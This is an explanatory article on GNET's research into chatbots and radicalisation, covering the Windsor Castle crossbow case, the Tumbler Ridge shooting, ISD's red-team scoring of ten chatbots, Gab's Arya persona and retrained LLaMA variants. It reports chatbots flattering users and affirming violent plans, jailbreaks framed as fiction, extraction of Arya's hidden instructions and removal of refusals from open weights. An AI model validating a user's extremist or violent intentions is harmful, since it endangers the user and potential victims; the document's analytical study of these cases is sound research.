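# GNET on chatbots, language models and radicalisation

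## What GNET is and how it came to write about chatbots

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) is an academic research initiative at King's College London that studies how terrorists and violent extremists use technology. It publishes reports and short signed essays called Insights. Since 2023, some Insights have dealt with large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words, and with the chatbots that companies and hobbyists build on them. These essays examine whether talking to a chatbot can draw a person into extremism and whether a chatbot can help someone plan violence.

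Three pathways recur in these essays. A companion chatbot, designed for friendship, romance or role-play, may affirm a user's violent ideas. Extremists may build a chatbot to spread their beliefs. A person who already intends an attack may get useful information from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### Who runs GNET and who pays for it

The Centre for Statecraft and National Security, a research centre in the Department of War Studies at King's, convenes and leads GNET, according to GNET's *What We Do*. At its May 2024 conference, GNET still presented itself as a project of the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation. A year later, it presented itself as a project of the Centre for Statecraft and National Security.

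GNET is the academic research arm of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which funds it. GIFCT is a body of technology companies that work together against terrorist use of their platforms. Four companies founded it in 2017 and turned it into an independent non-profit with its own staff after the 2019 attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, according to GIFCT's *About*. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the year's spending on GNET at $391,669, about 12% of GIFCT's total. GIFCT's own budget comes from its Operating Board, on which Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats, and since 2025 also from compulsory membership dues.

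So technology companies indirectly pay for essays about the misuse of their industry's products. This does not seem to have stopped authors from writing about the sponsors. By GIFCT's count, 65 of the Insights published in 2025 described attempts to exploit 18 of its member companies, and GNET flagged 48 accounts or pieces of content to members. GNET also gives members briefings and research that the public does not see. At the members' meeting that GIFCT (2026) reported in November, GNET briefed them on three themes, one of which was artificial intelligence.

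GIFCT's members include AI companies, but some important ones are not members. Five of the 39 members at the end of 2025 offered AI services, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had joined that year. Membership had grown to 44 companies by November 2026. In September 2026, GIFCT's *Membership* listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or the companion services Character.AI and Replika. The gap matters for this subject because GIFCT briefings do not bring those three companies any advice an Insight has for them.

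### What an Insight is

An Insight is 1,500 to 2,000 words long. According to GNET's *Write for Us*, prospective authors should send a 200-word outline instead of a finished draft, GNET will work with them on the piece after reading the proposal, and the fee is £300. GNET prohibits the use of AI in the writing. It wants Insights to be timely and "grounded in the examination or analysis" of actual groups, people or trends, rather than opinion.

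The guidance describes editorial selection and contact with the author, but no review by outside academics. An Insight therefore has roughly the standing of a commissioned article in a specialist magazine, and readers have to judge each one on the evidence its author presents. That evidence ranges from months of systematic monitoring to the author's reading of the news.

In its guidance, GNET also asks for practical recommendations to technology companies. This might tilt the collection towards articles that find a threat, because it is easier to recommend something when there is a threat to address. The tilt is not overwhelming, as GNET has also published sceptical articles, including one on whether chatbots will recruit terrorists.

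GNET published 120 Insights in 2025, by 101 authors from 25 countries. The authors range from doctoral students, for whom GNET ran a dedicated series, to established academics and research teams at counter-terrorism institutes. Each author argues in their own name. When two Insights contradict each other, as several on chatbots do, GNET has no position that settles the disagreement.

### From propaganda to conversation, and then to capability

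Before ChatGPT, researchers who worried about language models and extremism worried mainly about the volume of propaganda. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found agreement among the early studies that the models were too imperfect to produce masses of usable propaganda at one click. But the studies also expected the models to greatly reduce the work involved, so that fewer people could produce more propaganda in less time.

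ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew extremism researchers' attention to the technology. In February 2023, GNET published a paper on terrorists and AI, which a later GNET Insight counted among the few works on the topic. Propaganda was still the main concern. One early GNET essay was prompted by a January 2023 study by OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University on the use of language models in influence campaigns. The essay also observed that extremist groups had spent a decade making their propaganda more interactive, through video games, music and social media, and that AI could take this further. This idea later shifted the discussion towards chatbots, which are about as interactive as propaganda can get.

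GNET turned to chatbots a few months later, when *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) described language models as a new weapon for radicalisation on the message board 4chan. But Siegel's next essays, in August 2023 and February 2024, went back to deepfakes and to the generative AI tools of Hamas, al-Qaeda and Islamic State (GNET, *Author archive for Daniel Siegel*). GIFCT had meanwhile convened a working group, whose paper, *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism* (2023), covered generative AI as a whole. *AI Extremism* (2024), published by the European academic network VOX-Pol, included a typology that matched what AI models make possible with the types of extremist who might want it. All of this work treats AI as a tool that extremists use.

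Conversation with chatbots makes that assumption doubtful. In December 2025 two Insights appeared three days apart, both prompted by a warning from Jonathan Hall, the UK Government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, about chatbots designed to seduce users into terrorism. In the first (GNET, 2025), the author questioned the evidence for such a "terrorist chatbot" and the likelihood of one. In the second, *You Talkin' to Me?*, Allen (2025) considered radicalisation by a chatbot that was not built for that purpose, a possibility Hall had mentioned only briefly. In that case there is no recruiter, only a user talking to a commercial product.

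GNET has since moved on to other questions about AI. The ten newest entries in its *Posts tagged with 'Artificial Intelligence'* run from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover topics including deepfakes, money laundering, content moderation and a meme cryptocurrency. Only one of the ten titles mentions dialogue, and that essay, from January 2026, explores using chatbots to steer people away from extremism. Attack capability has been a prominent topic since July 2026. In July, GNET published Uri Klempner on how AI narrows the gap between intent and capability, and in August it published Daria Alexe on toxins and Nathan Heath on terrorist threats in AI governance. The most recent piece, by Akash Shah on 16 November, is about the Houthis, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and missile development.

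### How a chatbot works

Arguments about chatbots and radicalisation often turn on what a chatbot can pick up from its user, so a few technical facts matter.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. The procedure takes any piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the procedure again on the longer text. During training, developers set the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the predictions. The weights then stay fixed, so a user who talks to a chatbot every night for a month does not alter them, although the company may use the conversations to train a later model.

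The text that the model works on does change. It usually begins with the system prompt, an instruction that the user never sees, in which the operator can specify a persona such as a patient tutor, a jealous girlfriend or a dead ideologue. Giving a chatbot an extremist persona may take only a paragraph of text. The conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, comes after the instruction. If a user has spent forty messages on a fantasy of revenge, the model computes its next reply as a continuation of those messages. Many products also have a memory, which stores notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations. In this way, a chatbot can become closely fitted to one person without retraining.

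Developers also train their models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the weights so that the model produces more answers of the preferred kind. This makes chatbots helpful and polite. But people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the training also rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. The known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, goes further and says many chatbots "are designed to be sycophantic and simulate human connection", which can increase trust and emotional reliance. Simulated connection is a design goal in companion products, but sycophancy need not be intended in any product, since training on approval can produce it by accident.

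As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. The refusals are a learned tendency, like everything else the model does, and they can fail. A jailbreak is an input designed to make them fail, for instance by presenting a request as fiction. Users of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, do not need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without filters and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

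### What the evidence can show

GNET's stated research question is how extremist behaviour and content online relate to harm offline. For chatbots, this is two questions, one about extremist belief and one about violent action. Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs or to accept violence for them. Most people who hold such beliefs never attack anyone, and some attackers have very little ideology. Jonathan Russell, who chairs GIFCT's advisory committee, described the nihilistic violence that spread among young people online in 2025 as "post-ideological and post-organisational". A chatbot could conceivably change a person's beliefs without affecting their actions, or help with an attack without changing the attacker's beliefs.

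In either case, calling the chatbot a cause means that things would have gone differently without it. None of the evidence in the essays tests this directly. The cleanest test, which nobody could ethically run in full, would randomly assign people to talk with either an extremist chatbot or a harmless one and then follow both groups for years.

Court records come closest to real events. They can establish what a user typed, what the chatbot replied and in what order, as they did for Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after confiding in a Replika companion. If the plan came before the first message, the chatbot did not supply it. The chatbot may still have strengthened the plan, but a transcript cannot show whether it did. Court cases are also a selective sample, because they arise when something violent happened or nearly did, and people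 who had similar conversations and harmed nobody leave no record for comparison. The same selection problem applies to the 2025 attackers who had put questions to general chatbots. Press reports share these limits, and a journalist has also chosen which lines to quote.

Observation of forums shows what extremists say to one another about AI. GNET (2024) published a good example, by researchers at the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism who monitored far-right boards, mainly Gab, 4chan and 8chan, between April and July 2023. They found four main themes: a belief that AI was biased against the right, antisemitic conspiracy theories, ways around the models' restrictions, and malicious uses. This is decent evidence of interest and intent, although users of such boards boast. Many of the posts are complaints, which suggests that these users saw mainstream chatbots as hostile at the time.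 The posts don't show whether a chatbot has persuaded anyone.

Some authors talk to the chatbots themselves and publish the replies. Such an exchange shows that a system could give a particular reply on a particular day. It doesn't show how often the system would give that reply, because the same question can produce different answers and companies change their models without much notice. Authors are also poor stand-ins for vulnerable users, because they know which reply would make a good example and can keep asking until they get it.

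Red-teaming, or testing a system by posing as someone who wants to misuse it, is the disciplined version of the same exercise. The testers fix their prompts and scoring in advance, so they can report how often the system gives a particular kind of response. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examined general and companion chatbots across antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. It separated three phases, priming, reinforcement and behavioural escalation, which usefully distinguishes belief from behaviour. (ISD is independent of GNET but has written a policy paper for a GIFCT working group.) Still, such tests assess the chatbot's output and don't measure its effect on anyone's beliefs. With attack information, it is also hard to establish whether an answer gives a novice anything that a search engine or library would not, and whether the novice could act on it. *From Lab Expertise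 to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) starts from a *New York Times* report on biosecurity experts who obtained detailed suggestions about dangerous pathogens from public chatbots. Experts can recognise a good answer, but a novice may not be able to, so an experiment with experts doesn't show whether a novice could use the suggestions.

The remaining evidence is analogy. Authors infer what a chatbot might do from human recruiters, social media or fiction, which is a sensible way to find hypotheses about a new technology. How well an analogy holds depends on which feature it relies on. A human recruiter has a goal and can arrange a meeting, whereas an ordinary companion chatbot has no cause to recruit for. Other people see a social media post and may object to it or report it. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such audience, so reasoning from social media could understate the risk as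 easily as exaggerate it.

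## Companion chatbots and the Windsor Castle case

The argument that a companion chatbot can push a user towards violence relies heavily on one case. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, took a loaded crossbow into the private grounds of Windsor Castle and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks he had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), delivered after six days of psychiatric evidence, is the most detailed public account of the case.

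### The plan and the chatbot

Chail planned the attack before he started using the chatbot. He visited Amritsar with his family in 2018 and later said that the 1919 massacre there had angered him. He told a psychiatrist that in early 2021 he had formed a plan to assassinate the Queen, both to avenge the massacre and to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, and the judge was sure that he had made some of these applications to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", a reference to the royal estate in Norfolk. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

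He and the chatbot then exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and added that he was "very well trained". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. The chatbot reassured him, and he booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day.

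Other replies urged Chail to live. On 11 December, when he said he would probably die carrying out his purpose, the chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it replied that it would never let him die, but then agreed that death would unite them. Two months later, Chail told police that while hiding in the castle grounds he had remembered the line about living and had given himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted this. Neither Allen nor ISD mentions it in discussing the case, though it is important because the same chatbot had a part in both encouraging the plan and ending it. Sarai produced affectionate continuations of whatever Chail had just typed, with no position on the assassination, and some of them happened to favour his survival.

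### What the court found

Three psychiatrists gave evidence. They disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic (out of touch with reality), but disagreed less about the chatbot. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic but said the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

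The judge concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and that the psychosis had begun in September at the earliest. The idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness", because he had formed it earlier in 2021. By the end he had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app. Chail had described hearing a female voice and three male ones since childhood, and he believed the chatbot and the female voice were the same person.

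Hilliard made no finding that the chatbot had caused or hastened the attempt. In October 2023 he sentenced Chail to nine years' custody with a further five years on licence, under an order that kept him in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

The chatbot's role therefore seems smaller than commentators often suggest, though it may still have mattered. Chail told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor", and the reassurance of 22 December may have affected the timing. ISD goes much further, calling the case "paradigmatic" and describing a personal fantasy that evolved, through the conversations, into a belief system in which the killing was a moral act. But Chail's wish for revenge and his identity as a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*, both came before Replika, which counts against this account.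 He dated the identity to about April 2021.

### The mirror and *Taxi Driver*

Allen makes a more careful argument from the same case. He starts with John Hinckley Jr., who shot President Reagan to impress the actress Jodie Foster after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*. Nobody designed the film to incite violence, and Hinckley was the only viewer who went on to shoot a president. Allen reasons that if a film that is the same for every viewer can feed one man's delusion, a chatbot can do so more easily, because its replies depend on what the user has typed. The essay's title comes from the scene in which the film's protagonist challenges his own reflection, and Allen compares a chatbot to a reflection that answers.

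Allen thinks the danger is mostly to people who are already severely unwell. He doubts that chatting to a simulated serial killer makes the average user violent, any more than violent video games do. He writes that the system "learns to imitate" its user with every exchange. This is inaccurate, because the model itself stays the same, but the growing conversation can produce the mirroring Allen describes.

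Some research supports this. Allen cites a study suggesting that agreeable chatbots may increase "attitude extremity and overconfidence" in their users. ISD cites an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot was ten times more likely to respond affirmatively than critically. ISD also notes that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o over concerns that its agreeableness was reinforcing harmful beliefs. This is reasonable evidence that chatbots agree too much and that agreement can harden opinions, but holding an opinion more firmly is still far from accepting violence for it.

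Allen then claims that radicalisation by chatbot is exceedingly rare but "far more likely" than violence inspired by *Taxi Driver*. He gives no count of users to support this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 million people have seen the film and 500 million have used a chatbot. Hinckley would be one case in 50 million. Allen describes four cases of chatbot-linked violence or attempted violence, which would be one in 125 million, so the film would have the higher rate. Better figures might reverse this result, because chatbots have had only a few years to produce cases and the group that matters is deluded people who confide in them, whose number nobody knows. Allen also compares a single film with a whole technology. The murders he links to *The Catcher in the Rye*, the Beatles and *The Matrix* should surely be counted with Hinckley's case. He may well be right that a medium that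 answers back is more dangerous, but he is making a judgement about the mechanism and has not measured the risk.

The four cases are also weaker evidence of radicalisation by chatbots than they seem. Only two have a political element. One is Chail's, and the other is that of a 17-year-old in France who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack, which the authorities foiled. He says that ChatGPT partly radicalised him, but Allen reported this as an allegation in December 2025, and a suspect has an obvious reason to share the blame. The other two men had delusions but no apparent extremist cause. Alex Taylor believed that OpenAI had murdered his ChatGPT companion, and police shot him dead after he wielded a knife. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, who he believed was spying on him, after a chatbot had allegedly fed his paranoia.

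ISD also presents as documented an incident in which a chatbot "guided users to consider a mass casualty event". Its source is press coverage of a lawsuit against Google over Jonathan Gavalas and the company's Gemini chatbot, so this too is an allegation. None of these is a confirmed case of a chatbot radicalising someone. Strictly, neither is Chail's, because he formed his intention before he began using the app.

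### How often chatbots agree with extremists

Because there are so few cases, tests of how chatbots usually respond are useful. ISD published tests of ten chatbots in July 2026, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. Two analysts held parallel conversations with each chatbot, posing as someone who was curious about extremist ideas, already held them, or wanted to act on them. Each conversation ran for up to ten prompts. The first two were fixed, and the analysts chose the rest from a script or improvised them, pressing a chatbot harder when its responses became more permissive.

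This produced about 180 responses per chatbot across three ideologies, and 1,800 in all. The analysts scored each response for risk from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning that the response clearly validated or reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility.

| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | Responses scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
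| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA via MetaAI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, the chatbot of a social network popular with the far right, is an outlier. Among the nine mainstream chatbots, 54 responses, or one in 30, scored 4 or 5, and the three companions (Nomi, Replika and Character.AI) produced 33 of them. Nomi and Replika accepted the user's framing without challenge in 49% and 42% of their responses, against 3% to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. But Gemini did so in 24%, slightly more than Character.AI, so the label "companion" doesn't reliably predict whether a chatbot will challenge the user's framing.

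Nomi's answers also got worse as conversations went on. Its average score rose by 1.5 points between the first and tenth prompts, and in some conversations it rejected extremist claims at first but adopted them by the end. Replika's score rose by 0.8 and Claude's did not change. The mainstream chatbots did not become more careful when the user talked about acting, averaging 1.8 for the curious user and 1.7 for the one contemplating harm. In the mainstream replies that scored 4 or 5, the most common faults were endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging legal political action, such as protest, against a supposed threat. ISD reports that no chatbot, not even Arya, encouraged violence, although nine mainstream responses were uncritical of it.

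The comparison between companions and general chatbots needs some care, partly because ISD set up its companion characters to be "edgy", "judgement-free" and "unafraid to speak the truth", among other traits, which could explain part of the gap. It also tested only three companions. The report's text gives 48 mainstream responses that actively encouraged or escalated extremist views, but the breakdowns by ideology and by type of user each add up to 25. The design probably understates the risk in one respect, because ten prompts are very few compared with Chail's 5,000 messages.

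### Varga's "environment"

Allen sees the chatbot as reflecting a delusion that the user brings to it. Varga (2026) gives the chatbot a larger role in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, an Insight published on 9 July. He argues that counter-terrorism officials treat AI as an instrument, so they look for the extremist who is misusing it. He thinks an ordinary chatbot, working as its developers intended, can also be an environment, like "a room someone walks into", that shapes a user's grievances and intentions without anyone directing the process.

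Varga proposes five mechanisms:

- **Sycophantic validation:** the chatbot endorses a grievance that friends or relatives might have questioned.
- **Parasocial bonding:** the user forms a one-sided attachment to the chatbot, which Varga likens to an informant's trust in an intelligence handler.
- **Incremental normalisation:** each session begins where the last one ended, so the user does not notice how far the conversation has moved.
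- **Invisibility:** all this happens in private, where nobody who might intervene can see it.
- **Perceived autonomy of beliefs:** the chatbot returns the user's own language and reasoning, so the resulting beliefs feel self-made. Programmes that work by exposing an outside manipulator then have nobody to expose.

He says that the framework is his own and that parts of it extend established concepts to a new setting, but he does not say which parts. Validation and bonding have the firmest basis. He supports validation with research showing that training can produce sycophancy, and bonding with decades of work on people's attachment to conversational programs. He bases normalisation on a general principle of persuasion, that small commitments make larger ones more likely. Nomi's drift in the ISD tests gives this some support, although the tests showed a change in the chatbot rather than in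 a user. He cites no study of chatbot users for perceived autonomy, which he thinks may matter most in practice.

The invisibility claim is different because it concerns what the authorities can observe, not how anyone's beliefs change. It is also hard to refute, because a lack of outward signs counts as support and a case with signs can be treated as an exception. Chail's statement that he had lied to nearly everyone except Sarai seems to fit the claim, but he had been hiding his plan for months before he installed the app, so he did not need a chatbot to keep it secret.

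### Tumbler Ridge

Varga names five recent attacks or attempted attacks and concedes that in several the chatbot was mainly a planning tool. His clearest example of a chatbot as an environment is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

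OpenAI has confirmed that its systems flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", and that it banned the account and considered referring the case to police, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Mother Jones (2026) reported that staff debated the referral and company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting police.

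The claims about what the chatbot did to her are still allegations. Chiang reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) that victims' families filed seven lawsuits and 30 more plaintiffs followed in September. The provincial government has also sued. These complaints are the source of the claim that matters most for Varga, that ChatGPT used its memory feature to profile her grievances and became a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, according to Weichel in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). That argument concerns where the trial should be held and does not test the allegations.

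Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, has since published what it says are extracts from the chats, in which ChatGPT praised and advised her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The logs should settle what ChatGPT wrote, though they may not explain why she did it.

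Herberhold (2026) interprets the same shooting differently in *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’*, an Insight published two months before Varga's. Herberhold considers the motive unclear and thinks Van Rootselaar probably belonged to the True Crime Community, an online fandom devoted to mass killers. Herberhold lists warning signs that others could have seen: a photograph of Van Rootselaar with a gun, a Reddit post about deliberately setting fire to her home, and other posts about loneliness and family trouble. An ISD analyst told The Tyee (2026) that Van Rootselaar had an account on a platform featuring violent videos and had described herself as "addicted" to them.

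This is a problem for the invisibility mechanism, because much of her decline was in public view and OpenAI's staff had seen the private part too. Varga acknowledges that the company detected the threat, and blames the lack of any mechanism or law that would have turned its warning into a police referral. That criticism is fair, but it concerns how the company handled a warning, and it would hold even if the chatbot had no influence on her.

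### Watching conversations over time

Varga proposes that companies monitor how a user's conversations develop over weeks and months. They would look for growing fixation, a narrowing grievance, language that rehearses an attack, and research into how to carry one out. Companies would refer users who crossed a defined threshold to the police or intelligence agencies, and auditors could check the decisions afterwards. Varga says this would not be blanket surveillance because platforms already keep this data and scan it for safety. OpenAI has moved some way towards this approach, and says that under its revised rules it would now report the account it banned in June 2025.

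Varga has a commercial interest in the proposal. His GNET author note discloses that he founded Risk Analytics International, which developed a system for monitoring conversations between people and AI in real time. The essay gives no error rate for such monitoring, and his interest is a reason to ask how well it works, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The error rate is critical because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that the monitoring catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every real attacker. Human reviewers could clear many of them, but would have to make many thousands of judgements like the one OpenAI's staff faced in June 2025.

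Herberhold, who works with young people at risk of violence, warns that even an open fascination with killers does not by itself indicate intent. She wants specialist teams to look for a cluster of warning signs, and companies to freeze suspect accounts to preserve the evidence. ISD argues that banning Van Rootselaar did nothing to dissuade her and left her free to use other chatbots. It recommends referral and support for users who fall short of the threshold for imminent harm. An innocent user flagged by mistake would then receive an unwanted offer of help, which is much easier to put right than a police file.

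## Chatbots built to spread extremist ideas

Some chatbots are designed to promote a cause, unlike commercial products such as Replika and ChatGPT. Jonathan Hall has warned that terrorists could use such bots to recruit. They are easy to make, but it is much less clear that anyone has yet made one to recruit people, or that it would work.

### How people make them

The easiest way to build an extremist chatbot is to write a persona on a public platform. Character.AI lets users create a character by describing it, and other users can talk to it. Meta offers a similar tool, AI Studio. Its rules allow imitations of real people only if they have been dead for more than 100 years, but according to Futurism, an NBC investigation found Hitler chatbots on Meta's platforms.

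A company that runs its own service can put the ideology in the hidden system prompt. Gab, the far-right social network, launched its chatbot platform in January 2024 and had 91 characters a month later, as Gilbert reported in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. The characters included Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. Gab labelled some as parodies, but not Hitler or Trump.

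When given prompts designed to expose its instructions, Arya, the default chatbot, produced a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated." Chatbots can misreport their own instructions, but this list is consistent with Arya's results in ISD's tests. Since July 2025, Arya has also replied to people who tag it on X. It has posted tens of thousands of replies there, according to *Gab AI*, by the Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism.

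People who have a model's weights can go further and retrain the model, and no platform can then withdraw it. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved users on 24 February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on 4chan. Siegel reported that users shared guides to running and altering the model, and within two weeks of the leak had versions that produced antisemitic conspiracy theories. They also used LLaMA and Character.AI to make "Trinity", a Black woman who fetishised white men, and "Antifa Patty", a vegan, TikTok-obsessed caricature of a young left-winger. Other bots wrote violent sexual stories.

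Siegel's essay is now mainly of historical interest. His screenshots are good evidence that the bots existed and that amateurs could make them quickly, but they don't show how many people used the bots or what effect the conversations had. Siegel's fear that characters like Trinity would entrench prejudice is plausible, but they seem poor tools for recruitment because the joke depends on the user already sharing the stereotype.

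He also wrote that a model gets better at producing violent material the more people use it, and called this reinforcement learning. That is wrong, because use alone does not change a model's weights. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that someone has to carry out.

### Why the far right wants its own models

Siegel's description would have fitted Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, which did learn from its users. People on 4chan fed it offensive material until it denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

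The far right took a different lesson from this, as Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner found in *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the monitoring study of Gab, 4chan and 8chan. Users cited "Tay's Law", which holds that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist. They believed that only censorship prevented this, and many blamed Jews for the censorship. Tay is poor support for the "law", because it became racist only after a concerted campaign to make it racist. But people who believe the "law" see every refusal by ChatGPT as further evidence of a cover-up. Andrew Torba, Gab's founder, told his readers that unrestricted AI talks about "taboo truths no one wants to hear", and described an arms race with Silicon Valley.

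Much of the demand was therefore for a chatbot that would agree with its users and never refuse them. Users recommended ready-made models such as FreedomGPT and GPT4Chan because these were easy to use and had few safeguards. Some users had plans aimed at outsiders, including fake news and the infiltration of left-wing groups, but Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner do not describe anyone building a chatbot to win converts. A chatbot made for believers might still harden their views, as a sycophantic companion might.

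### Hall's terrorist chatbot

Hall's warning came from an experiment on Character.AI, which he described in the *Telegraph* at the start of 2024. One bot claimed to be a senior leader of Islamic State, expressed "total dedication and devotion" to the group and tried to recruit him, according to the BBC's *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*. He then made an Osama bin Laden bot, which expressed as much enthusiasm for terrorism, and quickly deleted it. Hall thought the people who made the other bots probably wanted to shock, experiment and possibly satirise.

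Hall (2025) gave the experiment only a brief mention and a footnote in his official report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, published in July 2025. He set out seven ways generative AI might contribute to terrorism and judged radicalisation by chatbot the hardest for the law to deal with. He feared a "closed loop" in which a lonely person already looking for extreme answers talks to a patient, friendly bot and hears no other view.

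Hall also took the popularity of "sex-chatbots" as a warning that terrorist ones could follow. His evidence for their popularity was an app store search for "AI Friend" or "Replika". Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, objects that it is unclear whether Hall means sexual services or romantic companions in general, and that both are a long way from terrorism. The objection seems right. The popularity of companions is evidence that people will form attachments to chatbots, which a recruiter could exploit, but not that terrorists are trying to do so.

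Hall wrote that he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation and saw little evidence of an existing problem that needed new laws. He also pointed out that a bot's output depends overwhelmingly on the user's questions, and that a bin Laden bot will provide a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. In July 2024, GNET published a less cautious essay, which stated that extremists "have used AI for interactive recruitment" and cited Chail's case and Hall's experiment as support. Neither example shows this, because Chail made his companion himself and Hall was testing a website.

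His legal argument is stronger. The UK's offences of encouraging terrorism require one person to communicate with others. A chatbot cannot commit a crime, and a user who talks to it in private publishes nothing. Since the conversation involves no offence, the bot's maker cannot be guilty of assisting one, however malicious the design. If the bot posts on a public platform, as Arya does, prosecutors would still struggle to prove that anyone knew what it would write.

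Hall's solution is to criminalise the tool. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 already makes it an offence to create a hacking tool for criminal use, even if the maker has not yet passed it on. Hall considered an equivalent offence for terrorist chatbots but saw problems with it. A broad version could catch satirists, as well as developers of general models who know that a few users will misuse them. A narrow version would require proof that the maker designed the bot to produce the limited kinds of statement that terrorism law forbids. He therefore proposed an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexuality.

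A hidden instruction like Arya's could be useful evidence under such a law, but it would be harder to prosecute someone who could pass off a chatbot's persona as a joke. Hall acknowledged that makers may be hard to identify or live abroad, and thought terrorism legislation might be valuable mainly as a signal to technology companies. In the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (December 2025), the Home Secretary agreed to include his recommendation in wider work on AI legislation but did not commit to creating the offence.

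### Allen's tests on Character.AI

Allen tried some of Character.AI's extremist personas. One, modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, recommended the Australian National Socialist Network as a "place to begin the path" towards fascism. Another, based on the far-right "Save Europe" memes, rejected violence but endorsed several identitarian groups and praised the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement. A third had a username that played on the name of the Christchurch attacker. When Allen asked whether it was modelled on him, it claimed to be a thermal camera from the future and described itself exploding into glitter.

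These are single conversations, and Allen gives no count of the bots tried or of how often they behaved this way. Even so, the first two replies are more worrying than praise for an ideology, because they direct the user to real organisations with human members. Allen found no evidence that genuine extremists had made any of the three bots.

Allen concludes that terrorist chatbots are "immanent", meaning that existing technology makes them possible, but not yet imminent as a widespread threat. Criminals have already made language models for fraud and hacking. A man in Massachusetts used a victim's personal data to create three sexually explicit chatbots that impersonated her and told strangers where she was. If a lone stalker can do this, a terrorist organisation surely can. Allen thinks reaching people is harder than building the bot, because a user has to find it and choose to keep talking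 to it, and the platform may take it down.

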